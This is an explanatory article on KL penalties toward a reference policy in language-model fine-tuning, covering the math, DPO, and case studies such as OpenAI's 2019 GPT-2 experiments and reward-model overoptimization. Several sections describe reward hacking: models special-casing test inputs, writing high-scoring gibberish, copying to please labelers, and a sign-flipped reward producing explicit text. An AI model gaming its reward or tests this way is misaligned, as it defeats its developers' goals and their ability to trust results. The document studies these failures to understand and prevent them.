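# KL penalties toward a reference policy as a normative anchor in fine-tuning

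## What a KL penalty is and what it does to a model

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes divergence from an earlier version of the model, called the reference policy. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The penalty subtracts an amount from each output's reward, and that amount grows with how much more likely the output has become than it was under the reference policy. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who published the underlying measure of the difference between two probability distributions in 1951.

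In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty at OpenAI to fine-tune the language model GPT-2. Most later work on training models from human judgments kept it, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it as the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026. But many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have dropped it, as Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course.

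The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to outputs, not on how good the outputs are. In effect, it makes the reference's behaviour a standard, and departing from it is worthwhile only if the added reward outweighs the penalty. This limits the damage from a flawed reward, but it also makes flaws in the reference harder to remove.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in an output gives the probability of the whole output. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a situation. A language model is therefore a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the output as the action.

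A language model usually goes through two stages of training before reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token over a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people prefer. They then train the language model to score higher on the reward model. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality people actually wanted. In mathematics and programming, a rule can often replace the reward model, for instance by comparing an answer with the known one. Researchers call such rewards verifiable.

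Optimizing a proxy can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises by means that do not raise the true reward. The risk grows as the policy moves away from where it started, because the reward model learned from comparisons of the early policy's outputs and its scores are less reliable on very different ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the policy writes.

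### The objective and how to compute it

Write π for the policy in training, π_ref for the reference policy, y for an output and r(y) for its reward. (Everything here is for a given prompt, which the notation leaves out.) The KL divergence of π from π_ref is

KL(π || π_ref) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

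E[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward over the policy's own outputs and the coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a policy that has moved 10 nats from the reference must have gained one unit of average reward just to break even.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are too many possible outputs. Ziegler and colleagues worked with 24-token continuations and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 different outputs. But a sample is enough for an estimate. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. In Lambert's short code example, the policy generates an output and both models process it. The program then takes the difference between the log-probabilities the two models gave each generated token, and sums these differences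 to get the estimate.

If the policy gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.41, 0 and 2.08. They sum to about 2.5 nats, nearly all of it from the last token. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reply's reward by about 0.25. The sum can be negative for a single reply if the reference gave it a higher probability than the policy did, but the expected value over replies sampled from the policy is never negative.

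The effect of the penalty depends on how this estimate enters the training code. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares the plain log-ratio with a popular alternative that is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. Both give the right KL divergence on average. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward also gives the right update on average. If the log-ratio is instead put into the loss function, where the software differentiates it directly, its contribution to the update averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. In fine-tuning runs on mathematics, that version was unstable, and putting the alternative estimator into the reward led to collapse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, puts the alternative estimator into the loss. That trained stably, although the update it gives is not exactly the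 one the objective calls for. Two teams that both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" may therefore have trained with different penalties.

### Why the direction matters

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies determines which changes the penalty discourages. KL(π || π_ref) is an average over the trained policy's outputs. It grows when the trained policy produces outputs that the reference rarely would, but it is affected little when the trained policy stops producing outputs that the reference would produce.

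Suppose a reference policy gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. KL(π || π_ref) is log(1/0.70) = 0.36 nats for a policy that always gives the first answer, and log(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats for one that always gives the third. Both policies have lost all their variety, but the penalty is much larger for narrowing to a rare answer than to a common one. KL(π_ref || π) averages over the reference's outputs instead, and it is infinite for both policies because each gives zero probability to answers that the reference sometimes gives.

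The literature calls KL(π || π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref || π) the forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that the forward version penalizes the policy for assigning too little probability where the reference has support, while the reverse version discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference. RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, which is the natural choice for containing reward hacking because the worry there is strange new outputs.

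### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, and nearly everything else about the penalty follows from it. The best policy is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference, multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale.

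The proof is short. Start from the objective for an arbitrary policy π and write the average as a sum:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp( r(y)/β ), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is Z times π_opt(y). Pulling out Z leaves

β log Z − β KL(π || π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that training with a KL penalty is best thought of as matching a target distribution defined by the reward and the reference policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole trajectory, not just a single reply.

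If the three answers above have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the rarest answer is the best. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing by the total, 1.75, gives the optimal policy. At β = 0.5 each multiplier is the square of its value at β = 1.

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
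|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Second answer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Third answer | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| KL divergence in nats | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

At β = 1, the policy that maximizes the objective still makes the best answer the least likely of the three, so this result is not a training failure. A policy that always gave the best answer would get a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 3.00, for a net score of −1.00, compared with 0.35 for the reference and 0.56 for the optimum. Each additional nat of divergence from the reference also adds less reward. The first quarter of a nat adds 0.46, and the next 0.86 nats add 0.57.

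Comparing two outputs a and b removes Z altogether, and what remains is the most useful form of the result:

log( π_opt(a) / π_opt(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

The log-odds between two outputs after training are their log-odds before training plus the difference in reward divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to find the value of β at which two outputs are equally likely. In the example, the third answer overtakes the second when β falls below 1/log 5, about 0.62. They describe β as a knob that chooses between outputs with higher reward and less support in the reference, and outputs with lower reward and more support. At β = 0.001, a value they call common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, which is more than 10^43, so the reference has hardly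 any effect on which output is favored when rewards differ.

Under this formula, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, since only differences between rewards matter, while doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. An output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. In practice, a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so the reference can make an output rare but seldom makes it impossible.

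### Rare improvements and rare cheats

The tradeoff is clearest when the reward is either 0 or 1, as when an output passes or fails a test. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that the policy never reaches a 100% pass rate while β is above zero and the reference policy is imperfect.

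If the reference gives the correct answer to a problem 5% of the time and the developer wants 90%, the odds have to rise from 1:19 to 9:1. That is a factor of 171, which requires β = 1/log 171, or about 0.19. If the reference finds the correct answer only once in a million attempts, the factor is about nine million and β has to be about 0.06. Cutting β to about a third is therefore enough to bring an answer that is fifty thousand times rarer to the same 90%. The difference between the two cases is clearer in the divergence, which is 2.4 nats in the first and 12.1 in the second.

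Dymetman makes the related complaint that the same β leads to quite different pass rates on different models, or on easy and hard problems. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes a β of 0.23 if the reference starts at 10% and 0.45 if it starts at 50%, and a reference that already passes 90% of the time needs no training. Dymetman would have developers choose the pass rate they want and calculate β from it.

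These formulas don't depend on how an output earned its reward. A program that passes its tests by special-casing the test inputs gets the same factor of exp(1/β) as a program that solves the problem. The penalty distinguishes outputs only by how rare they are under the reference policy, so whether it helps depends on whether cheats or real improvements are rarer there.

A KL penalty sometimes helps a good deal against reward hacking. Suppose correct answers start at 5%, an exploit starts at one in a million, and both earn the same reward. With β = 0.19, correct answers rise to about 90%. The exploit's odds relative to failure grow by the same factor, but it still ends at only about 0.002%. On a harder problem, the exploit may start out more likely than the correct answer, say at one in a thousand against one in a million. A β of 0.06 would be low enough to make the correct answer common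 if there were no exploit. With the exploit available, the policy cheats about 99.9% of the time, because equal rewards preserve the reference's thousand-to-one odds between the two. Raising β again would suppress both, so no value of β makes the correct answer common without the exploit.

The direction of the divergence makes a large difference in the same setting. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* also derives the optimum under a forward KL penalty. If an output starts with a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0, then with a β of 0.19 its final probability is about 0.02% under the reverse KL and about 81% under the forward KL. The forward penalty grows when the policy gives too little probability to what the reference usually does, so a policy can limit it by keeping about a fifth of its probability on the old behaviour and moving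 the rest to something the reference almost never did. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the forward version can even put probability on outputs that the reference rules out.

The reverse KL may not be better for every purpose, and the evidence on whether it better preserves old skills is mixed. The experiments in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, and measured how much of the loss in mathematical ability seen without a penalty each direction prevented. At 0.6 billion parameters the two were about equal, with the reverse penalty preventing 68% of the loss and the forward penalty 71%. At 1.7 billion the reverse penalty prevented 26% and the forward penalty 73%, and at 4 billion the reverse penalty left the model worse at mathematics than no penalty did. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, however, reports better results with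 the reverse direction when training on mathematics itself. These comparisons are rough because the same β does not give the same penalty strength in both directions.

The policy that training reaches can also differ from the theoretical optimum, because the formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. Dymetman tests what happens when it cannot, using a toy model over the 27 sequences of three symbols and a reward for the nine whose first and last symbols match. The policy conditions only on the previous symbol, so it generally cannot make the last symbol match the first. At β = 0.1, the theoretical optimum covers all nine sequences in the same proportions as the reference policy, but the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on a single sequence, which repeats one symbol three times. Real language models are far more flexible, and Dymetman presents the collapse as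 a qualitative prediction for them, not a guarantee. Still, the result is a reason to expect that a very small β will reduce variety more than the formula suggests.

### The reference as a prior

The formula for the optimal policy has the same form as Bayes's rule, since both multiply a starting probability by a factor and then rescale the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as actual Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Training approximates that posterior with a neural network, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

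The evidence must be between 0 and 1 to be a probability, so they assume rewards of zero or less. They suggest using the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive as the reward. With β = 1, exp(r) is then that probability, and the posterior is the distribution of texts from the reference given that they are inoffensive. Subtracting 2 from each reward makes the three-answer example fit without changing the optimum. The evidence for the three answers becomes 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and multiplying by the prior and rescaling returns 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Halving β squares the evidence, which amounts to counting the same observation twice.

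Without a KL penalty, the best policy under any reward with a single top-scoring output is to produce that output every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that a perfect reward would not help, because nobody would want a model that wrote only one output, even if it really were the best one. The need for a penalty even then is awkward to explain if the penalty is a patch on reward maximization, but it fits the Bayesian reading, because a posterior keeps whatever variety of the prior the evidence does not rule out. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the divergence term deserves more of the credit for RLHF's success than the reward maximization does.

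The Bayesian reading describes the optimum exactly, since the formula is the same, but it is weaker as a justification. Bayes's rule is a method for revising a belief, and a prior is justified if it is a reasonable belief to start from. The reference policy's probabilities record how often a kind of text turns up. Using them as a prior about how a model should behave treats frequency as a first estimate of quality, and the mathematics cannot justify that choice. If the prior is bad and the evidence is modest, even a correct update gives a mostly bad posterior. The rule also works just as smoothly when the reward favors the wrong behavior, as a sign flip in OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 experiments demonstrated.

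The developer also chooses the strength of the evidence by setting β, which determines how far the model moves from the reference. In ordinary inference, the data determine how far to move. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a strong penalty produces a modest update, and that as the penalty weakens, the model comes to treat the reward as absolute truth. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective so far gives little guidance on such settings, which leaves open how much weight the reference should have relative to the reward.

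### The same anchor without reinforcement learning

Some methods train on human preferences with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and the anchor is still there. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues obtained by reading the optimal-policy formula backwards. If π_opt follows from the reward, then the reward follows from π_opt:

r(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

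DPO combines this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption that the log-odds of people preferring one output to another equal the difference between the outputs' rewards. Z cancels in the difference, which leaves a formula for human preferences in terms of only the policy and the reference. DPO uses this formula to fit the policy to a set of comparisons.

The reference policy is therefore part of DPO's loss. Suppose people prefer output a to output b 75% of the time, odds of three to one. With β = 0.1, DPO's target is a policy whose odds of a against b are 3^10, or about 59,000, times the reference's odds. If people always prefer a, the target odds are infinite, so the policy can keep moving away from the reference without ever reaching them. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at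 the optimal solution. No term measures how far the policy has drifted during training, which they say is why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF with an explicit penalty.

### What a reference policy consists of

In 2019, the common explanation that the penalty keeps a model close to human language was nearly accurate. Ziegler and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on WebText, OpenAI's collection of web pages. For the tasks on writing style, they first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and used the result as the reference.

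Even that reference differed somewhat from how people write. For the style tasks, the team lowered the model's temperature to 0.7, which sharpens its predictions, to improve the quality of samples. At that temperature, a next token with a probability of 0.05, beside alternatives at 0.70 and 0.25, drops to about 0.02. The penalty measured departures from this adjusted model, so it penalized unusual wording more than its frequency in the training text would justify.

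Korbak and colleagues describe the training data of large models as mostly uncurated user content crawled from the web, in which some viewpoints, including sexist and racist ones, are overrepresented. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the data had all kinds of goals and skills. A model that imitates them faithfully will therefore reproduce common programming errors, and if half of people believe a misconception, it will assert that misconception in about half of its answers on the subject. The data also contains careful programming, but it may be rare there, and the penalty discourages the model from moving towards whatever is rare.

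Lambert notes that in current practice the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, which is the product of supervised fine-tuning. Its answers follow the demonstrations in the fine-tuning data, which may come from contractors working to a company's guidelines. Lambert's lecture mentions that the examples can also come from a separate teacher model, so a good part of the data may have no human author. In that case, the reference inherits the teacher's phrasing and mistakes.

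Developers can also use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning as the reference. That round has already trained the checkpoint towards whatever its reward favoured, including by accident. If the model learned to pad its answers because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, the reference now assigns padded answers a high probability, and the penalty discourages brief answers in the next round.

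## OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments of 2019: the penalty as part of the task

Anchoring a model to its own pretrained version began with a melody generator. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its tunes were dull, and 63% of its notes fell in stretches that repeated one note excessively. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following rules of composition such as staying in key and avoiding repetition, and used a KL penalty to keep it close to a fixed copy of the original network. The penalty came from control theory, but they used a model trained on data as the anchor, where the two methods they adapted had used the policy from the previous training step or a uniform distribution.

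The researchers didn't completely trust either the rules or the data, since the rules were an incomplete account of good music and data can contain biases. Combining the two almost eliminated the excessive repetition, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that its notes were about as likely under the original network as random ones.

A second experiment, on drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, went less well. The trained model produced more valid molecules, but they were simple and high in carbon, and their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings easily earned most of the other rewards and that carbon was already very common under the original network. The penalty for departing from that network therefore did little to discourage these molecules.

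The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits the idea to later work on chatbots by the same lead author, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). Jaques and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for asking questions and for signs that its users were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment and laughter. Without a KL penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and filled each turn to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Paid raters scored five qualities out of 7 each, and the totals were 14.0 to 14.7 with the penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 without it. The penalized versions drew more positive reactions than the original chatbot, but their quality ratings were no better. The penalty prevented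 damage, but the reward wasn't good enough to improve the conversations much.

### Teaching GPT-2 a style

Ziegler and colleagues cite both papers as the source of their KL term. Their advance was to combine it with a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from explicit human comparisons. In two of their four tasks, GPT-2 continued a passage of fiction, either in a "positive and happy" way or in a "vividly descriptive" one. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. Labelers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. They rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's outputs.

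For the two style tasks, the team did not fix β. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. So they chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 12 nats and the target is 10, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. That is the largest change the controller can make in one step, so doubling β takes about 35 steps. If the divergence is below the target, β falls, which lets the policy move further from the reference. The developer therefore chooses roughly how far the policy will depart from the reference, and the controller adjusts β to keep it near that target.

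The targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Over a continuation of 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 per token. This means each sampled token was, by geometric mean, about 1.5 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference. Over the whole continuation, that multiplies to a factor of about 22,000.

Labelers preferred the model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement, and collecting new ones as the policy changed didn't help on these tasks either. The team also trained a model to score well on an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews, and labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time. The labelers in these tests came from the same pool whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues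 warn that such a test cannot show whether those choices captured what the researchers cared about.

*GPT-2 preference learning* describes using OpenAI's released code to generate music and poetry, where quality is a harder matter of taste. After about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training, repetition seemed to decrease, but the results were not dramatically better than those of simpler improvements such as a larger model.

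### Three purposes for one term

Ziegler and colleagues use the KL term for two familiar purposes, to preserve variety (which they call an entropy bonus) and to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks only, the term is also "an important part of the task definition", because they asked people to judge style and relied on the term for coherence and staying on topic.

The labelers' instructions support this. For sentiment, labelers were told to choose the most positive and happy continuation, to consider the moods of the characters and narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative. For descriptiveness, they were told to consider only the quantity and vividness of physical detail. Neither set of instructions mentioned whether the continuation made sense or followed from the passage, though the instructions for summaries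 did call for text that makes sense on its own.

The second and third purposes are easy to confuse because both keep the policy near the reference. If the penalty is there to keep the reward model accurate, it guards against measurement error, so a better reward model needs less of it and a perfect one would need none for this purpose. But if the penalty expresses part of the goal, improving the reward model doesn't make it less necessary. Even a model that predicted perfectly which continuation people found happiest would not score a continuation higher for being coherent. The only substitute for the penalty is to ask the labelers about coherence too.

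If the penalty is a safeguard, β should depend on how far the reward model can be trusted, a factual question that researchers can answer by collecting fresh human comparisons. When the penalty is part of the goal, someone has to decide how much natural prose to give up for a given gain in happiness, and β sets that trade-off. In tests with the review classifier as the reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that a larger divergence gave higher scores and less natural samples. Choosing the KL target for sentiment was therefore partly a judgment about how much unnaturalness to accept.

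The reference can represent a goal only if its probabilities reflect that goal. A model trained on books gives coherent, relevant sentences a higher probability than nonsense, so its probabilities are a reasonable proxy for coherence, but it also gives a dull sentence a higher probability than a striking one.

### What happened without the penalty

The team also trained a model with no penalty, where the reward was the review classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. For all three passages they print, the model wrote the same continuation: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average reward was about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

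They then added a bonus for entropy alone, and this result helps to separate the penalty's purposes. The KL term splits into two parts:

−β KL(π || π_ref) = β × (entropy of π) + β × (average of log π_ref(y) over outputs from π)

The first part rewards variety and doesn't involve the reference. The second rewards text to which the reference assigns high probability. Jaques and colleagues had described the same two parts in their chatbot work. With only an entropy bonus, GPT-2's output varied a little from sample to sample, but it was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and it scored just as high. The anchor to the reference, rather than the reward for variety, had therefore kept the text readable.

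The experiment cannot separate the other two purposes. The classifier was trained on real reviews, which contained no word salad, so its score of 99.97% may have been wrong, which is the failure the safeguard is meant to prevent. But a string of enthusiastic words is arguably positive, in which case the classifier was right and the reward had left out the requirement to make sense. Both problems could also occur at once in the runs with human comparisons. When labelers saw only samples from the untuned model, nearly all the options were reasonably fluent, so the reward model had little chance to learn that gibberish was bad.

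### The reversed reward

An accident during the project showed more clearly that the anchor can keep text fluent without keeping its content appropriate. While reorganizing their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. GPT-2 learned to respond to every prompt, however innocent, with fluent, sexually explicit text.

The correct quantity to maximize for each output was

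r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Reversing the whole expression gives

−r(y) + β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

which rewards the policy for producing bad text and also for moving away from the reference. A policy trained on this would soon write nonsense, and Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward usually does produce incoherent text. But they add that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and that the model was still regularized towards natural language. These statements fit together if the KL term was reversed twice, once by itself and once as part of the whole. Its sign then came out right and only the reward's was wrong:

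−r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

In their video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, Jai and Writer reconstruct the bug in the same way, but note that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

With this objective, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted towards the text that the reward model scores lowest. The labelers had followed their instructions to mark explicit text as very bad, so the reward model had learned to give it very low scores, which the reversal turned into the highest rewards.

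The penalty could not prevent this because explicit fiction is ordinary language. Suppose the reference policy produced an explicit continuation one time in a thousand. A policy that always did so, and kept the reference's relative probabilities among explicit continuations, would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is within the 10 nats the team allowed for sentiment. A policy that always produced the same gibberish string of 24 tokens, each with a reference probability of one in ten thousand, would have a divergence of 221 nats, far above that limit.

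Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output" instead of gibberish. This is accurate only in the sense that the text was about the worst, by the labelers' rules, that GPT-2 might plausibly write. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of whether a similar error could be disastrous in a far more capable system, one participant objects that the output was nowhere near maximally bad. Another, who reports having made the mistake many times, says that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective usually learns nothing.

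That second observation is a reason to take the accident seriously, even though the harm was slight. A sign error is normally noticed because the system stops working. Here, GPT-2 could already write competent English before the reward was applied, and the penalty preserved that ability, so the run kept producing competent text while pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the production line.

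### Summaries that copied

The summarization runs also went wrong, even though their reward had the right sign. The team fixed β at 0.1 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and at 0.03 for Reddit posts, whose writers' own "TL;DR" summaries served as the human references. They collected 60,000 labels and kept gathering new ones as the policy changed. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

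The model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the source. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), also gives figures for the other models and reports what the researchers found when they checked 30 summaries from each model for statements that the source did not support.

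| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Untuned, then trained on human choices | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then trained on human choices | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. But accuracy can't fully explain why labelers favored copying, because they also strongly preferred copied text to the human references, which the researchers judged to be accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI suggests that labelers wanted to work fast and had settled on the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Their preference for copying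 was so strong that a program that returned the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model, 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

The KL penalty was poorly suited to preventing any of this. As a safeguard against errors in the reward model, it had nothing to correct, because the reward model correctly predicted that labelers would like copied sentences. The error was a mismatch between what the labelers liked and what the researchers wanted. Copying also incurred only a small penalty. Raising the share of copied sentences in news summaries from 8.3% to 97.5% requires a KL divergence of at least about 2.3 nats per sentence, if each sentence is treated separately. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.23 units of reward, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation. For Reddit, the same estimate gives about 0.05 units.

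A much larger β would have kept the model from copying by holding it close to the untuned GPT-2. That reference policy did have the missing preference, since it usually wrote new sentences, but its summaries were accurate only 6 times in 30.

Training increased copying far less when it started from the supervised model, and it is not clear why. It multiplied the odds of a copied news sentence by about 430 from the untuned start but by only about 2.2 from the supervised one. On Reddit the factors were 64 and 2. The reference's initial rate of copying can't explain the gap, because the supervised model copied news sentences about twice as often as the untuned one, which might be expected to make it easier to push toward copying. Better alternatives to copying might explain some of the gap for news, where the supervised model was accurate 19 times in 30, but hardly for Reddit, where it was accurate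 8 times in 30. The model trained from the supervised start paraphrased more, though much of the paraphrasing was false, and labelers preferred the model trained from the untuned start by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news.

### How the explanation narrowed

In OpenAI's next project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) dealt with the copying problem by changing how they worked with labelers. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often labelers agreed with researchers. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

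"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) kept the KL penalty, now anchored to a supervised model, but gave it only two purposes: encouraging variety and keeping outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training. The paper no longer described the penalty as part of the task, which was reasonable because labelers now judged how well a summary conveyed the whole post, and a summary that made no sense would be rated poorly.

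Later accounts of the penalty's purpose are narrower still. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the penalty as a way to reduce overoptimization of the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise introduces it as a response to policies that exploit the reward model's errors. But the penalty term is the same as in 2019, so if a reward leaves out something people want, the penalty still pulls the model toward the reference policy in that respect, whether or not the developer intended this.

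Choosing a reference policy meant deciding what to preserve, as another OpenAI team found when they trained models to summarize whole books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that they considered using the model from each round of reinforcement learning as both the starting point and the reference for the next. But reinforcement learning tended to reduce variety in unhelpful ways, and at one point their model strongly favored summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects", so they went back to the most recent supervised model each time.

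## Summarization and chat against an imperfect reward model: how much the penalty helps

To find out how much a KL penalty helps, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage of training, and human judgments are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. In most runs the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model after supervised fine-tuning.

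As the policy trained against a proxy, the proxy reward kept rising, but the true (gold) reward rose and then fell. The same happened with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy (the best of 30,000 answers to this one had a gold reward of 0.55), so the decline is clear only in averages over many prompts.

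### How true reward changes with distance

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the true reward well:

best-of-n sampling: true reward = d (A − B d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d (A − B log d)

True reward is measured in standard deviations of gold scores, with the starting policy at zero. The constants A and B depend on the method and on the proxy. Roughly, A sets how fast the true reward rises and B sets how soon it starts to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

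Under the reinforcement learning formula, the true reward peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1), where it equals B times d. It returns to zero when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than the one training started from.

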